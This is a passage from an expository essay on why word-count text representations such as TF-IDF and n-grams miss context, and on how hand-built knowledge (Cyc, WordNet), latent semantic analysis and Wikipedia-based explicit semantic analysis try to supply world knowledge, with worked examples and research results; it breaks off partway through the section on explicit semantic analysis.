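# Why word-based text methods miss context, and how far world knowledge closes the gap

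## How word-counting methods represent a text and what they lose

Programs that search, sort or score documents need to represent each document numerically. The simplest representation, usually called a bag of words, records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs, such as "fever" or "tax", but not where it occurs. Search engines and document classifiers relied on it for decades.

Human readers use world knowledge to understand a text. This includes common sense, the everyday things that nearly all adults know and seldom write down, and domain knowledge, the facts and word meanings that specialists know from their own field. Whether a machine needs world knowledge to handle text well has been debated since at least 1960, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good machine translation was impossible without it. Researchers have since tried to supply it by hand, from Wikipedia,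 from databases of facts, and by training neural networks on very large collections of text. Judging these attempts requires knowing what word counts leave out, so this section starts with how the counts are computed.

### Turning a text into numbers

*Term frequency and weighting*, a section of the 2008 textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives the standard definition of a word-counting method, which keeps the number of times each word occurs in a text and ignores the exact order of the words. In practice, each text becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that holds one count for each distinct word in the collection. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) do this for four Shakespeare plays in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. "Fool" occurs 36 times in *As You Like It* and 58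 times in *Twelfth Night*, but once in *Julius Caesar* and 4 times in *Henry V*. "Battle" occurs 1, 0, 7 and 13 times in the same plays, so the counts of these two words are enough to separate the comedies from the other two plays.

Raw counts have two faults. A hundred occurrences of a word are not a hundred times the evidence that one occurrence is, and a word that turns up in every document says nothing about any particular one. The usual correction is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). For a word t in a document d:

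tf(t, d) = 1 + log₁₀ count(t, d), or 0 if the word is absent

idf(t) = log₁₀ (N / df(t))

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain the term t. A term that occurs ten times in a document has a tf of 2, and one that occurs a thousand times has a tf of only 4. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" appears in one, which gives it an idf of 1.57. "Good" appears in all 37, so its idf is 0 and it has no effect on any comparison. Many older systems also deleted very common words, such as "the" and "to", at the start. These words are called stop words.

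To compare two documents, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products; the bottom line divides by their lengths. *Dot products*, from the same 2008 textbook, gives the reason for dividing: two documents with nearly the same content can lie far apart simply because one is much longer. If no weight is negative, the cosine runs from 0 (no weighted word in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

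A search engine treats the query as a very short document and ranks everything else by its cosine with it. Jurafsky and Martin work through the query "sweet love" against four miniature documents. "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.078. The second lacks "love", and its other word, "sorrow", is rare in this collection and therefore heavy, which lengthens the vector and dilutes the one match it has. A common variant, BM25, replaces the tf part with

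tf / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

where L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are settings. Repetition then earns less and less credit, and b controls the penalty for long documents.

The simplest kind of classifier uses the same vectors with one weight per word, set by training on labelled examples. It multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Counting the words that appear on a ready-made list of "negative" terms is the crudest version, with a weight of 1 for every word on the list and 0 for every other word.

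### Three sentences by hand

Take three short texts. A is "infection caused the fever", B is "fever caused the infection", and C is "sepsis raised her temperature". With the stop words "the" and "her" gone, the counts are:

| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| caused | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sepsis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| raised | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 |

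If these three texts are the whole collection, N = 3. Each of the top three words occurs in two texts, so its idf is log₁₀(3/2) = 0.176. Each of the bottom three occurs in one text, so its idf is log₁₀ 3 = 0.477. Every count is 0 or 1, so a word's weight in any text that contains it equals its idf.

A and B have the same vector, (0.176, 0.176, 0.176, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 3 × 0.176² = 0.093, each vector has length √0.093 = 0.305, and their cosine is 0.093 / (0.305 × 0.305) = 1. In the dot product of A and C, every term has a zero factor, so their cosine is 0.

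The score is therefore perfect for two sentences that make opposite claims about cause and effect, and zero for two that a doctor would file together. To connect A and C, a reader has to know that sepsis arises from an infection, that "temperature" here means the heat of a body and has nothing to do with weather or ovens, that a body temperature far enough above normal is a fever, and that "raised" reports a cause much as "caused" does. (Even then the right score is something short of 1. Sepsis is more than an infection, and her temperature may have gone up without reaching a fever.)

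A classifier can partly correct only one of these two failures. A and B have identical vectors, so any classifier that uses those vectors, however elaborate, must give the same answer for both. A and C have different vectors, but a classifier trained on labelled medical notes could learn high weights for both "fever" and "temperature" and so classify both sentences correctly. This works only for words that appeared in the labelled examples.

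### The four losses

The first thing word-counting methods lose is word order. A and B show this, as do the textbook's examples "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have the same bag of words.

Word counts also lose the fact that different words can mean the same thing. "Fever" and "temperature" occupy separate positions in the vector, as unrelated as "fever" and "carburettor". This matters often, because people usually pick different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A search engine that matches words exactly therefore has a low chance of a match on any single term, though a longer query gives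 it more chances.

Different words for the same thing make a program miss real matches. Ambiguity causes the opposite error, a false match, because the vector has only one position for all the senses of a word. For example, "temperature" in a ward note matches "temperature" in a bread recipe.

Finally, word-counting methods can't recover facts that the writer left out. Consider "She is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor crossed out the amoxicillin." The word "so" makes sense only to someone who knows that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Without that fact, a program could keep the word order, merge all the synonyms and pick the right sense of every word, and still be unable to determine why the doctor crossed out the drug.

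### Pairs and triples of words

The obvious way to recover lost word order is to count short sequences as well as single words. A sequence of n adjacent words is an n-gram; pairs are bigrams and triples are trigrams. With stop words removed, A contains the pairs "infection caused" and "caused fever", and B contains "fever caused" and "caused infection". They share no pairs, so the cosine falls from 1 to 0 if only pairs are counted. If single words and pairs are both counted, each text has five features and they share three, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The cosine between A and C stays at 0, because texts that share no single words can't share pairs either.

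Word order carries a lot of information, and most of what short sequences capture comes from the word just before. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested how well each predicted another 1.5 million words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next word, so lower is better. It was 962 for single words, 170 for pairs and 109 for triples.

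Counting sequences of words instead of single words makes the data sparse. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million possible pairs. Even if he had never used the same pair twice, he could have covered only about one in a thousand of them. The number of possible four-word sequences is about 7 × 10¹⁷. After "It cannot be", a four-word model trained on Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, one of which is a full stop. Ordinary phrases can also be missing. A training text may contain both "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". Jurafsky and Martin took eight words that naturally go together and counted their pairs in 9,332 questions put to a restaurant guide. Half of the 64 possible pairs never appeared.

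Smoothing methods give a little probability to word sequences that never occurred, but the crudest method, adding one to every count, badly distorts the counts of sequences that did. In the restaurant data, it cuts the effective count of "want to" from 608 to 238 because so many unseen word pairs receive a share of the probability. Classifiers have a similar problem, since the longer a sequence is, the fewer examples there are from which to learn its weight.

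N-grams also miss relations between words that are far apart. *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Massachusetts, dates the dominance of n-grams from 1948 to the 2010s and gives this limit as one reason they are an insufficient model of language. In "the infection that the night nurse had missed on Tuesday caused the fever", eight words separate "infection" from "caused". Counts of three-word sequences can't link the two, and counts of ten-word sequences would be of little use because almost no sequence that long would appear more than once.

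### Context and world knowledge

N-grams use context, meaning the words around a word. World knowledge consists of facts that a reader brings from outside the text. The two are easy to confuse because each can partly substitute for the other. In lecture slides for their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2012) ask which word comes next after "I notice three guys standing on the". They note that a guess could draw on "arbitrary world knowledge", but that simple counts of the preceding words do pretty well without it.

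Word counts also capture some facts about the world. In the restaurant questions, "want" is about six times as likely to be followed by "Chinese" as by "English". Jurafsky and Martin class this as more a cultural fact than a linguistic one, because it reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat. The model picked up this fact from the text without anyone adding it, a small, early example of something that matters a great deal for later language models.

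Still, the distinction helps identify which losses a better reading of text could repair. Word order is already in the text, so a program only has to keep it. Neighbouring words usually settle the sense of an ambiguous word, as "sepsis" and "her" do for "temperature" in C. Sameness of meaning is harder to recover, since nothing in A or C connects "fever" with "temperature". But a program that compares thousands of medical texts can find that the two words appear in similar contexts. With enough text, a program can therefore repair all three losses in principle.

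By contrast, a method cannot recover unstated facts by analyzing a sentence more closely. The penicillin sentence does not include the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so that fact has to come from a person, a database or another document. The distinction between stated and unstated facts is therefore not absolute, because one text may state what another omits, as a pharmacology textbook does here. Common sense is harder to find in other texts because people seldom write it down.

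### A measured failure in company filings

Finance offers a large and unusually well-documented example of how word counts can miss a word's meaning in context. Researchers had been measuring the "tone" of company news by counting negative words, often with a list from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which scholars had built for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tried that list on 50,115 annual reports, about 2.5 billion words, that 8,341 American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the "negative" occurrences came from words that are typically not negative in a financial document.

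"Tax" made up 4.83% of the negative word count and "costs" another 4.61%. "Liability" and "liabilities" together made up about 4%, but on a balance sheet a liability is something the company owes, and every company has liabilities. "Vice" appeared mostly in "vice-president", and "board" mostly referred to a board of directors.

The 73.8% figure counts occurrences, so a few very common words largely determine it. It also depends on the judgement of the two researchers, who considered the most likely financial use of every word that appeared in at least 5% of the filings. No panel of readers checked individual sentences. From this review, the researchers compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words. It shares 1,121 words with the Harvard list, which they had expanded to include inflected forms. The Harvard list lacked words such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement".

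Loughran and McDonald used share prices to test the lists independently of their own classification. If tone matters to investors, companies with more negative reports should do worse against the market in the four days from the filing date. They sorted the filings into fifths by their share of negative words. Returns fell with each step from the least negative fifth to the most negative under the finance list, but showed no consistent pattern under the Harvard list. In regressions that controlled for company size, industry and other factors, the Harvard measure had a t-statistic of −1.35, too weak to distinguish from chance, and the finance measure had −2.64.

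Then they replaced simple proportions with TF-IDF weights, and the gap closed, with values of −3.16 for the Harvard list and −3.11 for their own. This result weakens the case that domain knowledge is indispensable. "Tax" and "costs" occur in the vast majority of filings, so the idf factor reduces their weight almost to zero. The formula contains no information about finance; the misleading words happened to be the common ones. It also reduces the weight of "loss", which is bad news but occurs in more than 90% of the filings. The choice of list had only modest importance anyway, since the regressions explained under 3% of the variation in returns with either one.

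Rarer words cause a different problem by making a whole industry's reports look more negative than they are. "Mine" accounted for over a quarter of the Harvard-negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among drug companies. Because these errors are concentrated by industry, they don't average out as noise. TF-IDF is unlikely to help, because a word that clusters in one industry's reports appears in few documents overall and so keeps a high weight.

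Like the Harvard list, the general-purpose tool Diction proved unsuitable for judging the tone of filings, according to a later study of more than 77,000 of them described in Larocco (2015), *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)*. Even a specialist list gives each word one fixed meaning, and *Quantifying accounting* (2016), a set of slides from Lancaster University, says such lists deal only partially with context and meaning. Loughran and McDonald make a similar point about "increase" and "decrease", which are good or bad news depending on whether "revenues" or "costs" comes next. They did take some account of word order by checking the three words before each positive word for "not", "never" and similar words, because companies often put bad news in phrases such as "did not benefit".

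### Why the method spread anyway

Word counts take little memory and computation because a program need not store or multiply the zeros in a document's vector. *Bag of words model*, from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the example of a 300-word document and a vocabulary of 50,000 terms, where more than 99% of the vector is zeros.

Word-counting methods are also easy to inspect, because anyone who doubts a score can look up the words behind it. The problem with "liability" came to light this way. Loughran and McDonald chose the Harvard list because it was not proprietary, so they could see exactly which words contributed most to the totals.

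Word-counting methods work well on long documents with distinctive vocabulary. *Dot products* compares three novels using only three words, "affection", "jealous" and "gossip". Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* and *Pride and Prejudice* have a cosine similarity of 0.999, against 0.888 between *Sense and Sensibility* and Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*. Length helps because a writer can name the same thing in several ways. A textbook chapter on sepsis will use "infection", "fever" and "temperature" many times, so it will overlap with both A and C, whereas a four-word sentence can name each thing only once.

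## Hand-built knowledge and word statistics as first remedies (1960–2004)

Machine translation ran into the problem of unstated facts early, because a translator has to choose one meaning for every word. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. He estimated that at the end of 1958 the work occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year. Many research groups still aimed for fully automatic translation as good as a human's. Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the major American groups in the autumn of 1958 and concluded that they would not achieve it.

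### "The box was in the pen"

He gave his main reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called Little John is looking for his toy box. He finds it, and the text goes on: "The box was in the pen." Assume, as Bar-Hillel did, that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers of English pick the enclosure without noticing that they had a choice. The argument that a machine can't do the same has five steps:

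1. A good translation has to settle which kind of pen the writer means.
2. The neighbouring words don't settle it.
3. Readers settle it by knowing roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are.
4. No existing dictionary or program gives a machine that knowledge.
5. Nobody could supply a machine with all the knowledge of this sort that translation requires.

A French translation of "pen" has to use either "plume" or a word for a playpen. A translator could avoid this choice only if the target language had one word for both the writing tool and the playpen, which Bar-Hillel thought extremely unlikely.

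In the second step, Bar-Hillel criticized a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver that had started much of the research. Weaver proposed that a program look at N words on either side of an ambiguous word. He argued that with a large enough N the meaning must become clear, since someone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who use what they already know, and that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to computers.

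The toy box is actually a rather weak example of this. "Toy" and "Little John" both suggest a child, so a program that had merely counted which words turn up near playpens might well choose correctly with no idea of anyone's size. A second pair of sentences in the same appendix works better: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Like the two sentences about infection and fever, they have the same bag of words, so any method that starts from the bag must choose the same sense both times and be wrong once. For such methods the step is simply proved. A program that keeps the word order escapes the proof, but it still has to know that pens go into inkstands and that inkstands don't go into writing pens. (The Winograd schemas, a much later test of common sense, use pairs of sentences built on a similar principle.)

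The third step has held up in part. The deciding fact does come from outside the passage, though Bar-Hillel noted that it settles the meaning only in ordinary circumstances, since the sentence could belong to a fairy tale. But he had no evidence that the fact must be about sizes. A program could also use the cruder knowledge that people often describe things as being in playpens and hardly ever in writing pens.

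Nobody disputes the fourth step as a description of 1960. The conclusion depends on the fifth, which is the weakest. Bar-Hillel's colleagues kept asking why they couldn't just give the machine the facts. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. As he immediately conceded, though, people don't store these facts. They infer them when needed, and a machine could conceivably do the same. His remaining point is that nobody had yet made a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the right inferences at the right moments. That was a fair description of the research at the time, but it doesn't show that a machine could never do this.

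The main report calls the argument an almost complete demonstration that the goal is unattainable "altogether", while the appendix says "for the foreseeable future". The weaker claim held for decades, but the stronger one was wrong, because present-day language models correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen. They learned much of what they know from large amounts of text, an approach Bar-Hillel did not discuss.

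He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. His conclusion holds if they occur even occasionally, because a human editor then has to check the output. He also expected the remaining ambiguities to be hard to resolve. Even after a program cuts the possible English renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, four words may still have three translations each (3⁴ = 81). He guessed that the methods of the day left at least five or six words unresolved.

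The obvious shortcut was to pick each word's most frequent translation. Bar-Hillel warned against it because the result would read smoothly, leaving readers few clues to which sentences were wrong. He had the same worry about the specialist glossaries that researchers then used to bring in domain knowledge. A Russian word in a chemistry paper almost always has one particular English meaning, so readers are unlikely to notice when the glossary's translation is wrong.

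Thirty-five years later, *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) accepted nearly all of this, including the claim that a complete store of world knowledge is unattainable, but rejected the pessimism. It argued that a partial model of the world can still be useful, even if nobody can prove it correct. This seems the right reply to the fifth step, and it replaces a question of principle with one that researchers can measure, which is how much a given amount of knowledge improves a given task. By then researchers had two quite different ways of providing that knowledge.

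### Writing the knowledge down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build something close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had ruled out. His project, Cyc, employed people to write common sense as statements in formal logic, which a reasoning program could combine. By 1995 they had entered about a million statements, after roughly a hundred person-years.

General rules answer the point about infinitely many facts. Suppose that the store holds these three statements:

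- If one object is inside another, the outer object is larger.
- Toy boxes are larger than writing pens.
- Playpens are larger than toy boxes.

Reading "pen" as a writing tool makes the first two contradict each other, but reading it as a playpen doesn't. The first rule also covers inkstands, suitcases and refrigerators, so nobody has to write a separate entry for every pair of objects. But everyday rules have exceptions. A flower in a vase often sticks out of the top and may be taller than the vase. Stories break the rules altogether, so Cyc's builders divided its statements into separate contexts, which allowed vampires to exist in one but not in another.

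A further obstacle is that the reasoning program works on logical statements, while documents are written in English. Translating the English into logic already requires choosing between the two meanings of "pen". According to Nirenburg, Bar-Hillel recognized this circularity and thought that translating ordinary language into logic would itself depend on knowledge of the world.

WordNet, which a team under the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in 1985, was far more modest and much easier to use. It is a kind of dictionary arranged by meaning. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, as the noun "swing" belongs to six. Labelled links connect the synsets, mainly "is a" links (a swing in one sense is a plaything) and "part of" links (the same swing is part of a playground).

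Replacing words with synsets would address two of the four losses by merging different words for the same thing and separating the senses of an ambiguous word. The links between synsets also supply a few unstated facts. For example, the link from "amoxicillin" up to "penicillin" supplies the fact that the sentence about the allergic patient leaves out. But WordNet lacks most of the knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. It lists both of his meanings of "pen" but not how large either object is.

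Before a program can use synsets, it must work out which sense each word has in a text, a task called word sense disambiguation. Sanderson's *Retrieving with good sense* surveys attempts to do this. At first, researchers wrote rules by hand. One early program had rules for five words and chose the right sense about 90% of the time. One of its rules was that "type" near "print" probably means a metal block. A successor covered 6,000 words, but its builders concluded that the approach "cannot succeed on a broad scale". Another team wrote a small program for each word. The one for "throw" was six pages long, and they thought it should be ten times longer.

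From the 1980s, programs used existing reference books for clues. Michael Lesk's method compares dictionary definitions. In "There was ash from the coal fire", the dictionary defines one sense of "ash" as the powder left after something has burnt and the other as a tree. The definition of "coal" contains "burnt", so the method chooses the powder sense. Lesk reported 50% to 70% accuracy from what he called very brief experimentation. Such a method could interpret the toy box example correctly without any knowledge of size, if the definitions of "toy" and "playpen" both mention children. It could not tell the two inkstand sentences apart.

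### Extracting meaning from co-occurrence

The other response was to let a program find related words by itself. Words with similar meanings tend to appear in the company of the same other words, even if they rarely appear together. Latent semantic analysis, which Furnas, Landauer and three colleagues published in 1990, exploits this. (Furnas and Landauer had earlier measured how seldom two people choose the same word for a thing, and this was a proposed cure.)

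The method starts from a table X with a row for every word and a column for every document, filled with counts or weights such as TF-IDF. A standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits any such table into three factors:

X = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U is a pattern of words, each column of V is the matching pattern of documents, and S holds one number for each pair of patterns, its singular value, which measures how much of the table that pair accounts for. Multiplying all three factors gives X back exactly. Latent semantic analysis keeps only the k largest singular values and drops the rest:

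Xₖ = Uₖ Sₖ Vₖᵀ

Xₖ is the closest table to the original, measured by least squares, that k patterns can produce. In a real collection, k is usually a few hundred and there are tens of thousands of words, so words have to share patterns.

Take three tiny documents: D is "fever infection", E is "temperature infection" and F is "bank loan". "Fever" and "temperature" never occur together. The singular values are √3, √2 and 1. The pattern for √3 combines all three medical words, with "infection" weighted twice as heavily as the others, and the pattern for √2 combines the two financial words. The pattern for 1 is the contrast between "fever" and "temperature", positive for one and negative for the other. Keeping two patterns therefore throws away exactly the difference between those two words:

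| Word | Counts in D, E, F | Values after keeping two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| fever | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| temperature | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| infection | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| bank | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| loan | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The cosine between "fever" and "temperature" has risen from 0 to 1, and document E now has half a count of "fever", a word it doesn't contain. A search for "fever" will therefore find E. But D and E have become identical, so the search can no longer rank D, which does contain the word, above E.

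Ambiguous words are harder for this method. If F is replaced with a recipe, "temperature oven", using one pattern gives the recipe a count of 0.25 for "fever", because "temperature" appears in both medical and baking texts. Using two patterns changes the count to −0.25, which correctly separates the recipe from "fever". The result therefore depends on the number of patterns, k, which users choose largely by trial and error. Each word also still has a single row for all its senses, and the table does not record word order.

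Even so, the method recovers a good deal of word meaning. In 1997 Landauer and Susan Dumais ran it on about 30,000 encyclopedia articles and then gave it 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language. It answered 64.4% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. This was almost exactly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries, and the program used no hand-coded word meanings. But a synonym test covers only one of the four losses, and a program could do well on it without any information about the sizes of boxes and pens.

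### Dictionary senses in search

Researchers could test WordNet cleanly on search engines because they had collections of documents with standard queries and human judgements of which documents were relevant. They could run the same search with words and then with senses. In the first large attempt, Ellen Voorhees built a program in 1993 that assigned WordNet senses automatically, and tried it on five collections. According to Sanderson, results got worse on all five, and Voorhees thought the most likely reason was that the program had assigned wrong senses.

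Voorhees ruled out that explanation in her next experiment, *On Expanding Query Vectors with Lexically Related Words*, by choosing the synsets herself, so the figures are an upper bound on what an automatic version could achieve. She picked an average of 2.7 synsets for each of fifty queries in TREC, a large search evaluation run by the American standards institute. A program then added their synonyms and every directly linked word at half the weight of the original terms, which gave each query an average of 12.8 new terms.

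Adding the words made almost no difference. Average precision, which is higher the nearer the relevant documents are to the top of the list, was 0.3408 without the added words and 0.3397 with them. The first hundred results contained 46.9 relevant documents on average either way. Following longer chains of links or giving the new words more weight had larger effects, but made results worse over the whole set of queries.

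Part of the reason was that WordNet lacked some of the terms the queries needed. Version 1.3 had no entry for "toxic waste" or "genetic engineering". More often the missing item was a proper name or a highly technical term that no general dictionary would include, such as the National Rifle Association in a query about that organisation's supporters. Wikipedia later filled many of these gaps. Missing entries can also make an expanded query worse than the original. For a query about investment in biotechnology, WordNet had plenty of words for "investment" and "capital" but no "biotechnology", so Voorhees added "biomedical science" and "gene" as the nearest substitutes. The expanded query put too much weight on money and too little on biotechnology, and the number of relevant documents in the first hundred fell from 52 to 33.

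The other reason was that TREC queries were long. Each one included a description, a narrative and a list of concepts, so it already contained many of the related words that WordNet could add. When Voorhees tried shorter queries in 1994, hand-picked synsets helped significantly, but choosing synsets automatically could still make retrieval worse.

### How accurate the choice of sense must be

Because automatic programs choose the wrong sense so often, it matters how many mistakes a search engine can tolerate. Sanderson, in *Word Sense Disambiguation and Information Retrieval*, measured this without labelling thousands of words by hand. He created artificial ambiguous words in 22,173 Reuters news articles, for example by replacing every "banana" and every "kalashnikov" with "banana/kalashnikov". Since he knew which word was originally in each place, he could set a simulated disambiguator to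 any level of accuracy.

Ambiguity alone did little damage to search. When Sanderson merged words in groups of ten, cutting the vocabulary from about 40,000 words to 4,000, search still worked well except for queries of one or two words. Mistakes in resolving the ambiguity did more harm. With words merged in groups of five, a disambiguator that was right 75% of the time gave worse results than leaving the words ambiguous. At 90% accuracy, results were about the same as without it, and slightly better on the shortest queries.

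No program of the time could reliably make fine distinctions between word senses. Ng and Lee labelled 192,000 occurrences of 191 words by hand to train their program, which chose the right WordNet sense 63.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for always choosing the most frequent sense. David Yarowsky's program reached 92% on twelve words, but its task was easier because it used only 1,042 broad categories for the whole of English. People struggle with fine distinctions too. When Adam Kilgarriff tried to match occurrences of 83 words to dictionary senses, 60 of the words had at least one use that no single sense covered.

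The 90% figure may not hold in every case, however. Sanderson merged words at random, and he noted that the real senses of a word are often related. Confusing a newspaper as a business with a newspaper as an object will usually harm search results much less than confusing bananas with rifles.

Gonzalo, in *Indexing with WordNet Synsets Can Improve Text Retrieval*, got a more favourable answer from real senses. Gonzalo and three colleagues used texts in which people had already marked the sense of each word, divided them into 177 documents, and wrote a summary of each, about 22 words long, to serve as a query. The search succeeded if the summary's own document came first. Sanderson converted their results into these success rates:

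| How the texts were represented | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|
| Words | 48% |
| Correct word senses | 53.2% |
| Correct synsets | 62% |
| All possible synsets of each word | 52.6% |
| Synsets, 30% of them wrong | 54.4% |
| Synsets, 60% of them wrong | 49.1% |

Merging synonyms, which addresses the loss that Furnas and Landauer had worried about, accounts for about nine points of the gain, and separating the senses of ambiguous words accounts for about five. Synset retrieval also withstood more errors than retrieval with Sanderson's artificial words had, and it still beat plain words when 60% of the synsets were wrong. This is the best result for hand-built knowledge in the period, but the test was small and favored the method, because each query had one correct answer and people had done the disambiguation. Senses lost their advantage over words when the top five results were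 counted, with both finding the right document 84% of the time.

### Why other words in the text were usually enough

Matching plain words is resilient to ambiguity because a document that shares several words with a query usually uses them in the intended sense. A search for "bank" alone will return documents about rivers as well as money. If the query is "bank economic financial monetary fiscal", hardly any of the documents that contain several of those words will be about rivers, even though the program never represents word senses. Krovetz and Croft, in *Lexical Ambiguity and Information Retrieval*, found that resolving ambiguity had little effect on documents that shared many words with the query.

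They also found that most words are used mainly in one sense. In a collection of computer science abstracts, 75.6% of the query words either had only one sense or had a dominant sense that was the one the searcher wanted. A disambiguator can correct almost nothing in those cases, but it still has many opportunities to introduce errors.

If this account is right, knowledge should help most where there are few surrounding words, and it mostly did. The short queries already mentioned are one example. In another, Smeaton and Quigley used WordNet on image captions averaging 5.9 words, again with senses chosen by hand, and found significant improvements. Sanderson points out that almost any added words would probably help with texts that short, so the captions are weaker evidence for WordNet than they seem.

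One automatic method did improve search with long queries, and it used no dictionary. Schütze and Pedersen gathered the contexts of each word in the collection and grouped similar ones. For "ball", there might be a group for formal dances and separate groups for tennis, football and cricket, which a dictionary would lump together. Their program avoided rare senses by keeping only groups with more than fifty occurrences. Representing each word by both the word itself and its three best-fitting groups improved search by 14%. The experiment covered only 25 queries, many of them over a hundred words long, so it is weak evidence about ordinary searches. Still, the senses drawn from the collection fitted its subject matter better than general dictionary senses did.

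### Senses and phrases in classification

Results for classifiers were similar. By 2004 researchers had tried adding compound nouns, proper names and WordNet senses to the usual word counts, on four document collections in two languages. They tested two very different classifiers: Rocchio, which represents each category by a kind of average of its training documents, and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the categories by the widest margin. Over repeated splits into training and test documents, the additions did not improve either classifier's accuracy enough to be worth using.

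Co-occurrence methods worked somewhat better, at least in some cases. In *Using Bag-of-Concepts to Improve the Performance of Support Vector Machines*, Sahlgren and Cöster replaced words with automatically derived concepts and found the concepts a useful supplement to words for certain categories, but not a general replacement.

A classifier also has labelled examples, which a search engine lacks, and these can link "fever" with "temperature" without a dictionary. WordNet should therefore help more when examples are scarce. Experiments soon afterwards supported this. Using WordNet to measure how closely nouns are related improved accuracy on Reuters news and newsgroup messages when there were twenty or fewer training documents per category.

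## Adding Wikipedia to word counts (2005–2011)

WordNet depended on trained editors, who could write only so many entries, and up to half of the distinct words in the standard test collections for text classifiers were missing from it. Wikipedia, by contrast, was written by volunteers, who by late 2005 had produced nearly a million articles in English, totaling over 300 million words. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had 65,000 articles. In *Overcoming the Brittleness Bottleneck using Wikipedia* (2006), Gabrilovich and Markovitch, two computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, proposed using Wikipedia to give text classifiers the knowledge they lacked. They tested the idea more fully in a 2009 journal article, *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*.

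### The case for an encyclopedia

Gabrilovich and Markovitch objected that a classifier trained on a bag of words can use only what a document states explicitly, and only if the document uses the same words as the training documents. Such a classifier can't connect the headline "Bernanke takes charge" with central banking unless "Bernanke" appeared in earlier labelled headlines. A reader who sees "Ciprofloxacin belongs to the quinolones group" may know that ciprofloxacin is an antibiotic and that Bayer makes it, but the sentence states neither fact. They traced most of the weaknesses of word counts to this lack of world knowledge. This explains two of the four losses well, sameness of meaning and unstated facts. It doesn't explain the loss of word order, because that information is in the text and the program discards it.

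A program would need the knowledge in an encyclopedia's articles to understand them, a circular problem that Bar-Hillel had noticed. Articles, even detailed ones, also leave out the common sense that their readers already have.

Gabrilovich and Markovitch used Wikipedia articles without needing a program that could understand them. Articles and documents are both plain text, so a program can use the usual word weights to measure how well a document matches each article. If a headline matches the article "Federal Reserve", the program adds "Federal Reserve" to its description of the headline. They called the method explicit semantic analysis because its units are articles with recognisable names, whereas latent semantic analysis produces unnamed patterns of words. An earlier version, from 2005, used the categories of the Open Directory Project, a hand-made web directory.

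### From words to articles

The method first discards articles that are too short, have too few links or only list the events of a date. In the November 2005 snapshot, this left 171,332 of 910,989 articles. Each remaining article counts as one "concept".

The program then builds a table with a row for every word and a column for every article. Each cell holds the TF-IDF weight of that word in that article, scaled so that long articles don't dominate. The program also sets the weakest weights of very common words to zero. "Link", for instance, had a nonzero weight in 106,988 articles before this step and in 838 after it.

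A word's row is its representation, a list of how strongly it is tied to each article. A text's representation is the average of the rows of its words:

v(text) = (row(w₁) + row(w₂) + … + row(wₖ)) / k

The program still compares two texts by taking the cosine of their vectors, but each position in a vector now stands for a Wikipedia article instead of a word.

Averaging also helps with ambiguous words. Take "I purchased a mouse and a screen", with invented weights for four articles:

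| Article | "mouse" | "screen" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse (rodent) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mouse (computing) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Computer screen | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Window screen | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

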